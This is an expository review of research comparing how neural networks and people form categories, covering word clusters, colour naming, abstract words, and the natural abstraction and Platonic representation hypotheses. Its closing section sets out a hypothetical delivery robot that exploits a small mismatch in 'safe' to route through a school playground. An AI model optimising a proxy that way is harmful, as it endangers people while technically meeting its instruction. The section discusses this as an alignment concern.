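A cleaner test is to keep a network's design the same and change only its training, as Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) did with faces in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models that learn to discriminate face geometry*. Networks trained on photographs of faces could hardly recognise faces from geometry alone, because they could succeed on the photographs without learning it. Networks trained only on faces without texture had to learn geometry, and they readily recognised faces with texture too. Training images can therefore determine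 which cue a network uses, at least for faces.

The case for explaining the difference by experience is even stronger for cultural categories. A person who had never come across a mooncake or a Chinese knot would probably have trouble with the Western and Eastern objects too, but we wouldn't conclude that they form a different kind of category. For outlines, the two views are partly compatible. A network that calls a cat-shaped patch of crosses a crossword puzzle has a different category of cats from ours, even if different training could have given it one more like ours.

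## Word categories: boundaries, typical members and compression

A language model can learn from text what a picture doesn't show about a category, such as what its members are for and where they come from. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the categories in language models' vectors with lists that psychologists compiled in the 1970s. The lists cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. They come from Eleanor Rosch's studies of typicality and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of borderline cases.

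The researchers found that models draw roughly the same category boundaries as people but often differ on which members are typical. They also concluded that models compress their categories more than people do, but this is much harder to establish.

### Boundaries

Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' vectors, so they studied more than 40 downloadable models with up to 72 billion weights. For each word, they took the context-free vector, which the model stores before reading any text. They also put the word in a neutral sentence, such as "This is a robin", and took its vector from every later layer.

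The researchers looked for categories in these vectors using k-means, a standard method for dividing points into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its items, then repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. They set K to the number of human categories and measured agreement between the clusters and those categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is an exact match.

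Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the context-free vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which used models' vectors to put about 90 percent of items in the right category. That study calculated each category's mean from members whose category was already known. k-means uses no category labels, so it may divide words by something else, such as how common they are.

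The figure of 0.45 is also doubtful. A table in the same paper lists context-free scores for each model and set of items, and none is above 0.3. For Llama 3.1 70B, all three scores are below 0.04. The claim that models share people's boundaries is therefore better supported for the later layers than for the context-free vectors.

BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 at its best layer, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. Most current language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next token from earlier ones. Word2vec and GloVe, a similar older method, also did about as well as modern models.

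Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding language and producing it may require different designs. Encoders still did better when the researchers compared only model families with similar training data, which makes the data a less likely explanation. But three of those four families were decoders, so the advantage could be specific to the fourth, T5, rather than common to encoders. A decoder's vector for "robin" must also help predict the next word, and k-means uses the whole vector, including whatever part does that.

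The researchers repeated the tests in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, using machine translations of the items. In these languages, though not in English, larger models matched the human categories better than small ones did. A likely reason is that the small models had learned from too little non-English text.

### Typical members

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". They then correlated the order of the items with the order people had given them. Some of the results for context-free vectors were:

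| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text network | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most decoders had correlations with typicality below about 0.15. RoBERTa's vectors also had almost no relation to typicality, even though RoBERTa is an encoder much like BERT, so being an encoder doesn't guarantee a higher correlation.

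The correlations were usually even weaker in the layer that best separated the categories. BERT's fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues see a trade-off in which the layers that best separate categories lose the differences between members of the same category. Neural collapse would have the same effect in an image classifier.

However, a model could represent typicality without placing typical members closer to the category's name. In the layout that Park and colleagues found in Gemma, typicality can't lie along the animal direction, so closeness to the word "animal" would largely miss it. The paper also describes its measure inconsistently, because its tables refer to distance from the centre of a cluster instead of from the category's name. This simple similarity measure doesn't match people's ratings well, but a probe trained on typicality ratings might do much better.

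### Two phases of training

Shani and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B at 57 checkpoints during training, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then rose more slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23.

The quick rise followed by slow improvement resembles the learning curves in Saxe and colleagues' theory, but this study measured all the categories together, so it can't show whether broad ones formed first. Other measures of the network, such as how many dimensions its vectors effectively used, also changed quickly and then slowly. The researchers interpret the move to earlier layers as a sign that the model found a more efficient way to represent meaning. But if several layers agree with people about equally well, a small change can determine which layer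 agrees best. The individual checkpoints were noisy, and the researchers followed only one model.

### A score for compression

Grouping things saves information but loses detail. Someone who hears "bird" has fewer possibilities to consider than someone who hears "thing", but doesn't know whether the bird is a robin or a penguin. Shani and colleagues combined the two effects in one score:

L = complexity + β · distortion

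Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the mean of its group. The constant β sets how much distortion counts, and the researchers used β = 1. For n items, the complexity is:

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) · the sum of s · log₂ s over every group, where s is the group's size

This is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. Picking out one of eight items takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the items are in two groups of four, someone who knows the group still has four possibilities left, which takes 2 bits:

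complexity = 3 − (4 · 2 + 4 · 2) / 8 = 1 bit

The complexity is 0 when all eight items are in one group and 3 bits when each item is in its own group, where the distortion is 0. A low L therefore means that the groups are few or uneven in size, that the members of each group are close together, or both.

Complexity depends only on group sizes. Two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit whether they separate birds from trucks or mix them, so only the distortion can reflect meaning.

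K-means clusters of every model's vectors scored better on this measure than the human categories, at every number of clusters tried. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer and more useful for flexible reasoning.

### Whether models compress more than people

The comparison favours the models because it scores both groupings by distances in the model's space. K-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small, whereas people formed the human categories without seeing the model's vectors.

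We can see the effect with the tomato, milk, lipstick and table from the odd-one-out task. Suppose a model's vectors separate food from other things by 2 and red things from other things by 4:

| | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 2 |
| Milk | 1 | −2 |
| Lipstick | −1 | 2 |
| Table | −1 | −2 |

If we group by colour, every item is 1 away from its group's mean, so the distortion is 1. If we group by food, every item is 2 away, and the distortion is 4. The complexity is 1 bit either way, so L is 2 for the colour groups and 5 for the food groups. k-means would choose the colour groups, and a person who grouped by food would look inefficient. But if the two distances were swapped in the person's own space, L would be 2 for the food groups and 5 for the colour groups, and the model would look inefficient.

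The best possible k-means clusters can't have more distortion than any other grouping with the same number of groups, even if the vectors are random and contain nothing about the words' meanings. The complexity term also tends to favour k-means, because complexity for a given number of groups is highest when the groups are equal in size. Ten equal categories have a complexity of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and ten uneven clusters have less.

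The size of the vectors also affects the score. Doubling every entry quadruples the distortion but leaves the complexity unchanged, so β = 1 has no fixed meaning unless researchers first scale the vectors to a common length. If the items have an average squared distance of 2 from their overall mean, putting them all in one group gives an L of 2. Ten equal categories have a complexity of 3.32 bits, so their L is at least 3.32, and the most "efficient" choice might be to have no categories at all. The paper lists scores between 1.32 and 2.47 for 13 models, all below the minimum for ten equal categories.

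The researchers tried eight sentences and four ways of combining a word's tokens, and repeated k-means from different starting points. They checked that most of their words had only one or two meanings, and that results didn't depend on how models split words into tokens. They also examined how β changed the balance between complexity and distortion. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from one prompt or one unlucky clustering. But none changes the main comparison, which compares people's categories with clusters fitted to the model's own vectors.

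A fairer test would use a space based on people's similarity judgments, such as the 49 dimensions that Zheng and colleagues derived from the odd-one-out task. Researchers could then score both the human categories and the model's clusters in each space. Comparing the human categories with random groups of the same sizes could also show how much of the available structure those categories capture.

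A model starts with context-free vectors and relies largely on its later layers to combine the pieces of a word and choose between its meanings. Llama models split the items into 2.19 tokens on average, and averaging the stored vectors for "pen" and "guin" might give little information about penguins. When Shani and colleagues used vectors from the neutral sentences instead, k-means clusters still scored better than the human categories, though worse than clusters of context-free vectors, so the result doesn't depend on removing context. But a neutral sentence does little to draw out a model's knowledge of an item, and the researchers didn't ask the models to sort the items or rate their typicality.

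The study also provides little support for the idea that people's categories are inefficient because inefficiency makes them more flexible. Its evidence is that models' L values did not correlate significantly with their scores on the MMLU exam (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). With only 13 models, the study could have missed a weak or moderate correlation, and the exam doesn't test how people use categories. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are only one way to examine how models and people organize meaning.

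### Efficient colour names

Colour is a better test of whether human categories are efficient, because psychologists have measured how different any two colours look to people. Languages vary in how many basic colour words they have and where they draw the boundaries. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed that all languages nevertheless balance complexity and accuracy.

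In their account, a speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. The speaker's perception is a little uncertain, so the theory represents it as a probability distribution centred on the true colour. It uses a space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The score for a set of colour words is:

F = I(M; W) − β · I(W; U)

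M is the speaker's perception, W is the word and U is the colour. The complexity, I(M; W), is the number of bits of information the word gives about the perception, and the accuracy, I(W; U), is the number it gives about the colour. A lower F is better, and β sets how much added complexity a one-bit gain in accuracy justifies.

Suppose there are two reds and two blues, all equally common. Speakers never confuse a red with a blue, but when they see a red, they think it is 60 percent likely to be the right shade and 40 percent likely to be the other one. The same goes for blues. Four possible vocabularies then have these values:

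| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One word for reds and one for blues | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two words, each for one red and one blue | 1 bit | 0.03 bits |
| A word for each shade | 2 bits | 1.03 bits |

Having a separate word for each of the four shades adds one bit of complexity but only 0.03 bits of accuracy, because speakers can hardly tell shades of the same color apart. The vocabulary with one word for reds and one for blues therefore has the lowest F of the four vocabularies when β is between 1 and about 34. The vocabulary that mixes reds with blues is never the best, because it is just as complex but gives the listener almost no information.

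Each value of β has a best possible score, and the vocabularies that achieve these scores form a curve from simple to complex. A language with three colour words and one with eleven can both be on that curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages lie close to it and that their categories resemble those of the theoretical vocabularies. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains new categories at certain points, which suggests how colour vocabularies could grow.

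Much of the evidence comes from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colours. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) notes, however, that the best three-word vocabularies differ somewhat from the real ones.

The theory can also explain why people are inconsistent about borderline colours. A speaker who sometimes calls turquoise "blue" and sometimes "green" has a less complex vocabulary than one who follows an exact boundary, and may lose little accuracy. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same account to names for household containers and animals, so the evidence for efficiency extends beyond colour.

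The account simplifies how people talk. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that it assumes listeners interpret each word as well as the information allows. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) adds that such models usually leave out how a speaker chooses between words in a particular situation. For example, someone referring to one of two blue cups may say "navy" when "blue" would normally be enough.

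### Naming colours in English

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, tested whether language models also have efficient colour categories. They asked 39 models to name the survey's 330 colours, choosing from a fixed list of English words. The models received each colour as the three numbers that screens use for its red, green and blue content. Models that can process pictures also received coloured squares.

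Many of the models matched English speakers poorly, even though they had learned from enormous amounts of English. They often used a simpler vocabulary that made fewer distinctions. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English, but Llama 3.3 70B did badly despite being both. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest, but no model matched English speakers completely.

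Some of the other models had sensible categories that differed from English ones. The color categories of Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B looked more like those of languages in the World Color Survey about which little text exists. When Imel and Zaslavsky followed Olmo 2 32B through training, its agreement with English rose only slightly while it learned from ordinary text, and most of the improvement came with training on instructions. Studdiford and colleagues had found that instruction training was also the best predictor of human-like similarity judgments.

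The larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse, when shown the actual colours instead of numbers, though smaller models seemed to improve. All the models struggled with coordinates from the space that matches human perception. People who write about colours online often use screen codes but rarely these coordinates. The models may therefore have learned which codes go with which names without representing how similar the colours look.

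### Passing colour words from learner to learner

A model that names colours like an English speaker may just be copying English. To find out which categories models tend to form when they have no words to copy, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner's answers become the next learner's examples. If all the learners share biases, the language should gradually reflect them.

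Psychologists had already done this with people. Xu and colleagues (not the researchers who used a reverse dictionary) randomly assigned two to six invented words to the 330 colours. They taught one person a sample of these pairings, asked that person to name all the colours, and taught a sample of the answers to the next person. Over 13 generations, the categories became more regular and more like those of real languages. Researchers later found that the categories had also become highly efficient.

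Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the experiment with four large models. In each generation, the model received a new prompt containing some of the previous generation's answers, then labelled all 330 colours. The words were invented, and the prompt described the colours only as having "features". The chains started with 2 to 14 words.

All four models turned the random systems into nearly efficient ones, typically within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 ended with as wide a range of systems as human languages have, from simple to complex. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B ended with simple systems that made few distinctions.

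A simple colour-naming system can easily be efficient. One that uses the same word for every colour has no complexity and no accuracy, which puts it exactly on the theoretical curve, but it is useless for communication. The evidence for Gemini is stronger because it also kept more complex vocabularies efficient. The researchers also shifted each final system around the colour grid, so that every category kept its shape but covered different hues. This made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less like human ones, so both properties depended on where the category boundaries fell as well as on the categories' shapes. The results were less clear for the other models.

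Prompt length may explain the difference between the models better than colour does. A chain with 14 words required a model to learn from 84 examples at once, and most of the models collapsed to a simple system straight away. All four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may handle such prompts better.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficiency and are not merely imitating their training data. The invented words rule out copying English names directly, but a model might still recognize three numbers as a colour code and fall back on categories it had learned from text. This possibility is made more plausible by a further experiment, in which the researchers asked Gemini to label circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when they described the circles by pairs of numbers, which they attribute to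 the lack of text connecting such numbers with how the circles look. When it saw pictures instead, its categories became increasingly compact. This suggests that the tendency to form neat categories isn't specific to colour, but the researchers didn't measure whether the circle categories were efficient.

### Why the two studies disagree about people

Shani and colleagues find people's categories less efficient than models' clusters, while Zaslavsky's theory puts people near the best possible score. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites both results side by side. They don't contradict each other, because the two studies measure efficiency differently:

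| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| What people or models group | Words for everyday things | 330 colours |
| What grouping loses | Closeness in the model's vectors | Information about colours as people see them |
| The value of β | 1 | The one most favourable to each system |
| The standard of comparison | Clusters that k-means fits to the model | The best possible score for that β |

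The same human category could easily score badly in the first study, because its members are far apart in the model's space, and well in the second, because a listener can learn a lot from it about what a person saw. Colour alone doesn't explain the difference, since the names for containers and animals also support the theory when researchers measure meaning by human standards.

Letting β vary also matters, because a fixed β would mean that one balance between detail and simplicity is right for everyone. On Zaslavsky's account, having many colour words doesn't make a language inefficient if its speakers need the accuracy.

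The colour study gives some independent support to the idea that models compress more than people. Many of the models used simpler colour categories than English speakers, and three of the four chains of learners lost distinctions that people's languages keep. These comparisons use a space based on human perception, so they lack the built-in advantage that k-means had. But Gemini kept about as many distinctions as people do, so not all language models compress strongly.

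### Abstract words

People can see colours and handle furniture, but they can't point to justice or a theory. Many psychologists think that people understand abstract words such as "justice" and "theory" partly through feelings, social situations and bodily experience. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether language models describe these words the way people do.

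Researchers repeated an experiment in which people had listed properties, situations or associations that came to mind for abstract nouns. They gave 293 of these nouns to 21 AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked for four answers each time. They then sorted the answers into four kinds. For "art", for example, "painting" would refer to something a person can see, "awe" to a feeling and "creativity" to another abstract word.

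The models gave many more word associations than people did, and far fewer inner states and emotions. Their overall share of answers about sensing and acting was closer to people's, but they often gave such answers for different words. For each kind of answer, the researchers measured the correlation across nouns between how often people gave it and how often a model did. The best model's average correlation was about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 words and a different way to sort the answers, the figures were about 0.33 and 0.91. Models agreed with one another much more than with people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

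Using a language model to sort most of the answers can't explain the gap, because the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when people sorted the answers of three models instead. The human figures set a demanding standard because they compare averages over many people, whose individual habits largely cancel out, while ten runs of one model are more like asking one person ten times. The first experiment also differed in language, since people answered in German and the models received English translations. These differences may exaggerate the gap, but they don't explain why so many models leave out the same kind of answer.

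The models did much better when asked directly about these kinds of meaning. In a third experiment, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. So the models can often identify words that involve emotion, even if they don't mention emotion when describing them.

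Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine two Gemma 3 models, and found latents whose activity followed people's ratings on most of the qualities, though some also responded to unrelated words. Strengthening a latent for inner states made the smaller model mention such states more often. The researchers regard these edits as a check on what the latents represent, because forcing a latent to be active doesn't show that the model would use it without the edit.

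## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

When language models described abstract words such as "justice", they agreed with one another much more than with people, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. But if very different learners all divided the world in much the same way, the reason could be that the world itself makes some categories more useful than others. Two hypotheses make versions of this claim.

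### Natural abstractions

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2021), begins with a claim about the physical world. A tree has thousands of leaves, each at its own angle, but almost none of this detail affects anything a mile away or a year later. A short summary, such as the tree's species, size and location, is usually enough to predict such distant effects. Wentworth thinks that most systems are like this and that people's concepts are these summaries. The post also claims that many kinds of learner will find approximately the same summaries. In a later talk, Wentworth argued that science could not work as it does unless short summaries were often sufficient for prediction.

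Wentworth wanted to test the hypothesis by building an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format. Researchers could then check whether different learners had found those abstractions. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research programme, proves several of the programme's theoretical results but criticises its progress.

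One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that a summary can be useful without being the only useful one, since cultures and schools of science divide up the same subject differently. Another thought the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because people's idea of justice depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

A reply in the same discussion conceded that people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. On this view, there is a gap between each natural concept and any other, so any two learners who both have a concept of snow have the same one. That would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. It also means that a missing concept doesn't count against the hypothesis, and that to refute it, critics have to find two learners with similar but different concepts.

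Languages draw the boundaries between colours in different places, but real colour vocabularies are nearly as efficient as possible. The world and human eyesight therefore seem to narrow the range of likely colour categories without determining a single set.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and text are the shadows. If the hypothesis is right, larger networks with more varied training recover more of the reality behind them.

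Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect different networks to arrive at similar representations. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are also better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

They also worked out what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. Some networks learn to distinguish things that occur close together from things that don't. With perfect training, the dot product of two things' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

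PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)))

Suppose cats appear in 10 percent of scenes, sofas in 20 percent and both in 6 percent. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.06/(0.10 × 0.20)), or about 1.10. If captions mention every cat and every sofa, the words have the same probabilities as the things, so a network trained on captions ends up with the same similarities as one trained on pictures.

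But suppose writers leave out the sofa in two-thirds of the scenes that have a cat. "Cat" and "sofa" then appear together in 2 percent of captions, and "sofa" appears in 16 percent. The PMI falls to ln(0.02/0.016), or about 0.22, and the two networks no longer match. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds only if pictures and text both preserve all the information about an event. They give the example of a belief in free speech, which is much easier to write down than to photograph.

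To measure agreement between real networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used an image network's vectors to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model's vectors to find the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists. Better language models agreed more with image networks, but the score only reached 0.16, or about 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten. Unrelated vectors would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects large differences between the networks or strong agreement obscured by noise.

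### How the measures can mislead

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first involves the length of the vectors. Many measures compare every entry in one network's vectors with every entry in another's. When the vectors are long and the pictures few, some entries match by chance, so even random numbers score higher as the vectors get longer.

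The second involves the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 2 layers each give 4 pairs, while two with 128 layers each give 16,384, so the best match between the deeper networks tends to be higher by chance alone.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as the threshold, τ. The corrected score is:

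corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of image and language models. On CKA, a common measure that compares the whole layout, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they represent things.

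*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore depends heavily on what that measure detects.

### Broad agreement and different details

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other car, because there are few to choose from. Among millions, an image network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so they pick different pictures even though both are good matches.

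When the researchers compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 among 15 million pictures. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so the measure still worked. Agreement held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1 percent of pictures instead of the nearest ten. Ten neighbours were about 1 percent of the collection in the original test, so that test and Gröger's measured whether networks put things in the same broad groups.

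Learners trained on different kinds of data can still agree substantially on categories. For example, an image network trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text can both group cars together, but they agree much less about which two cars are most alike.

The disagreement may not lie entirely inside categories. Koepke and colleagues also correlated image models' distances between ImageNet photographs with language models' distances between the photographs' long captions. When they averaged each class, the correlation was 0.79, which is 84 percent of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of image networks. Within classes, it was 77 to 85 percent as high as between image networks. Relative to image networks, then, image and language models agreed about as well inside categories as between them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing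 description can't explain the whole gap.

The predicted growth in agreement is also in doubt. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, and the trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predict text. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, newer models' agreement with image networks levelled off. They also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in which agreement depended on how much information two kinds of data share.

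Evidence from networks that predict the results of actions is mixed. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers built such networks on existing image networks and trained them on five simulated control tasks. Those built on transformers became more like a strong reference network during training, but the one built on ResNet did not.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a philosophical objection about what any agreement would mean. It accepts that networks' vectors are similar, but argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. This objection seems answerable, because in the idealised proof representations could converge on a set of similarities equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI).

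*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Measures based on what varies together can't determine what a representation is about. If two networks both relied on the branches in bird photographs, for example, they could agree perfectly even though neither had learned the category of birds.

### Dimensions that many image networks share

A single similarity score doesn't show what two networks have in common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked at what 162 image networks share, using 12 photographs of each THINGS object. They broke each network's similarities down into 50 dimensions without negative values, much as researchers had done with people's odd-one-out choices.

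The researchers matched each network's dimensions one to one with those of every other network. A dimension's score was the average squared cosine between it and its matches, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Before this correction, a dimension with a cosine of 0.9 in half the other networks and 0.3 in the rest would score (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed at 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions were therefore far from identical across networks.

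People then looked at the top photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and said what the photographs had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions and 4 percent of the most shared. Of the most shared, 80 percent grouped things by meaning, such as animals or food, sometimes along with appearance. The shared dimensions also followed object categories more closely. In the most shared tenth, about 78 percent of the variation was between kinds of object, whereas in the least shared tenth, about 71 percent of the variation was between photographs of the same kind of object.

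The researchers next asked why some networks had more widely shared dimensions than others:

| Factor | Networks compared | Effect on a network's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 64 trained on the same labels | Not significant |
| Amount of training data | 6 on a smaller and 6 on a larger ImageNet | Not significant |
| Number of weights | 162 | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Labelling accuracy | 101 | Correlation of −0.04 |
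| Training with or without captions | 9 on the same pictures | Not significant |
| Visual task | 23 with the same design and data | Highest for recognising objects and scenes |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the shared dimensions. The evidence for this conclusion is good for size and accuracy but weaker for the training objective, because the task clearly mattered in the last row and comparisons of 9 or 10 networks could easily miss a real effect. The tests also concern a network's average, so they don't show why a particular dimension, such as the one for animals, keeps reappearing.

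Networks with more widely shared dimensions better predicted people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in a visual area of monkeys' brains. Within each network, the more widely shared half of the dimensions predicted 42 percent of people's choices and the other half predicted 37 percent, while guessing would predict 33 percent. The difference between the halves is reliable, but both figures are well below the noise ceiling of about 67 percent.

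These findings fit Wentworth's hypothesis, since monkeys, people and networks would all find the same summaries if the structure of the world favoured them. But the likeness could also arise because people built these networks for tasks they find useful, as Mahner and colleagues point out. Training nine of the networks further on human-like similarities made eight of them more like the rest, so training networks to match people can itself produce shared dimensions.

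Removing an unshared dimension changed a network's similarities between objects about as much, on average, as removing a shared one, so the unshared dimensions are not just noise. A large part of how each network arranges objects is therefore specific to that network and has no obvious description in human terms.

### Chess concepts and new words

Machines may learn some useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in AlphaZero's vectors that represented chess concepts, and kept those that human games did not account for well. They showed positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters. All four then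 did better on further positions of the same kind.

People can therefore learn a category that is missing from human chess. The study included only four players, so it doesn't show how widely this holds. A grandmaster who chooses AlphaZero's moves more often also may not group positions as AlphaZero does, because the player might have found a different rule that leads to the same moves.

The grandmasters learned from examples because no words existed for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin words for such concepts. A new word could name a machine's concept for people, or a precise human concept for a machine. To show this can work, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. People could already describe both properties,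 so the demonstration supports using new words to give instructions. It provides much less evidence about whether people could learn a concept that only the machine has.

### Concepts that get lost between models

Having a category and being able to explain it are different abilities. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how well one language model can work out and restate a concept that another is using. One model, the sender, follows an instruction such as "mark jokes that end with a surprise" and labels some texts yes or no. The other, the receiver, reads the labelled texts and writes down the rule it infers from them. The sender then labels new texts using that rule, and the researchers compare these labels with the ones the original instruction gives.

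They measured the match in bits. Suppose the sender says yes to half the texts, and disagreements between the two sets of labels are equally common in both directions. If the labels agree on 90 percent of the texts, each set gives 0.53 bits of information per text about the other, out of a possible 1. If they agree on half the texts, neither set gives any information about the other.

The researchers tested 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review on 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights. They estimated how the match would improve as models became more capable. Their standard was how well the best models conveyed simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Models already met this standard for 321 concepts, were still improving on 884, and seemed to level off below it on 65.

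The 65 concepts often depended on who wrote a text and for whom, as with a community's in-jokes or a comic persona that a writer keeps up across many works. Neither more labelled texts nor a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, improved the match. Adding four examples to the instruction helped in only two models, and raised the match by just 0.006 bits in those. It is more certain that the group exists than that any particular concept belongs to it, because many concepts lay close to a boundary between groups.

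People nevertheless agree on many of these concepts. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those (76 percent). For example, annotators largely agreed about whom a dark joke was aimed at. Conversely, people agreed poorly on about half of the concepts that had such studies and that models could pass on or were getting better at passing on.

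The two kinds of test are not equivalent, because the human studies measured whether people gave the same labels, while the models had to put the rule into words, which people might also fail to do. Some of the human studies also used memes or television scenes, which contain pictures and voices as well as words. However, the models labelled the 65 concepts as consistently as the other concepts, but the largest models agreed with one another least on those 65. This suggests that each model may have a fairly stable category of its own, which differs from other models' and could differ from people's.

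### Giving instructions across a mismatch

Wentworth hoped that natural abstractions would make AI much easier to align with what people want, because a machine would already have the concepts people use in instructions. The evidence is most encouraging for broad categories of visible things, such as cars and animals. But instructions also use words like "safe", "fair" and "offensive", whose meanings depend much more on people's purposes and social groups.

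Even a small mismatch can matter if a machine searches for the best member of a category. Suppose a delivery robot has to take the fastest safe route. It classes 900 routes as safe, and people would agree about 891 of them, or 99 percent. If the other nine are the fastest because they cut through a school playground, the robot will choose one of those nine. A test on randomly chosen routes would rarely reveal the problem, so testers should check the routes the robot prefers.

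The dimensions of a network's vectors that people can name are mostly the ones that many networks share, and these also match human judgments best. Someone who checks only those dimensions will therefore tend to find human-like categories, even if the network's mistakes come from dimensions without a clear meaning.

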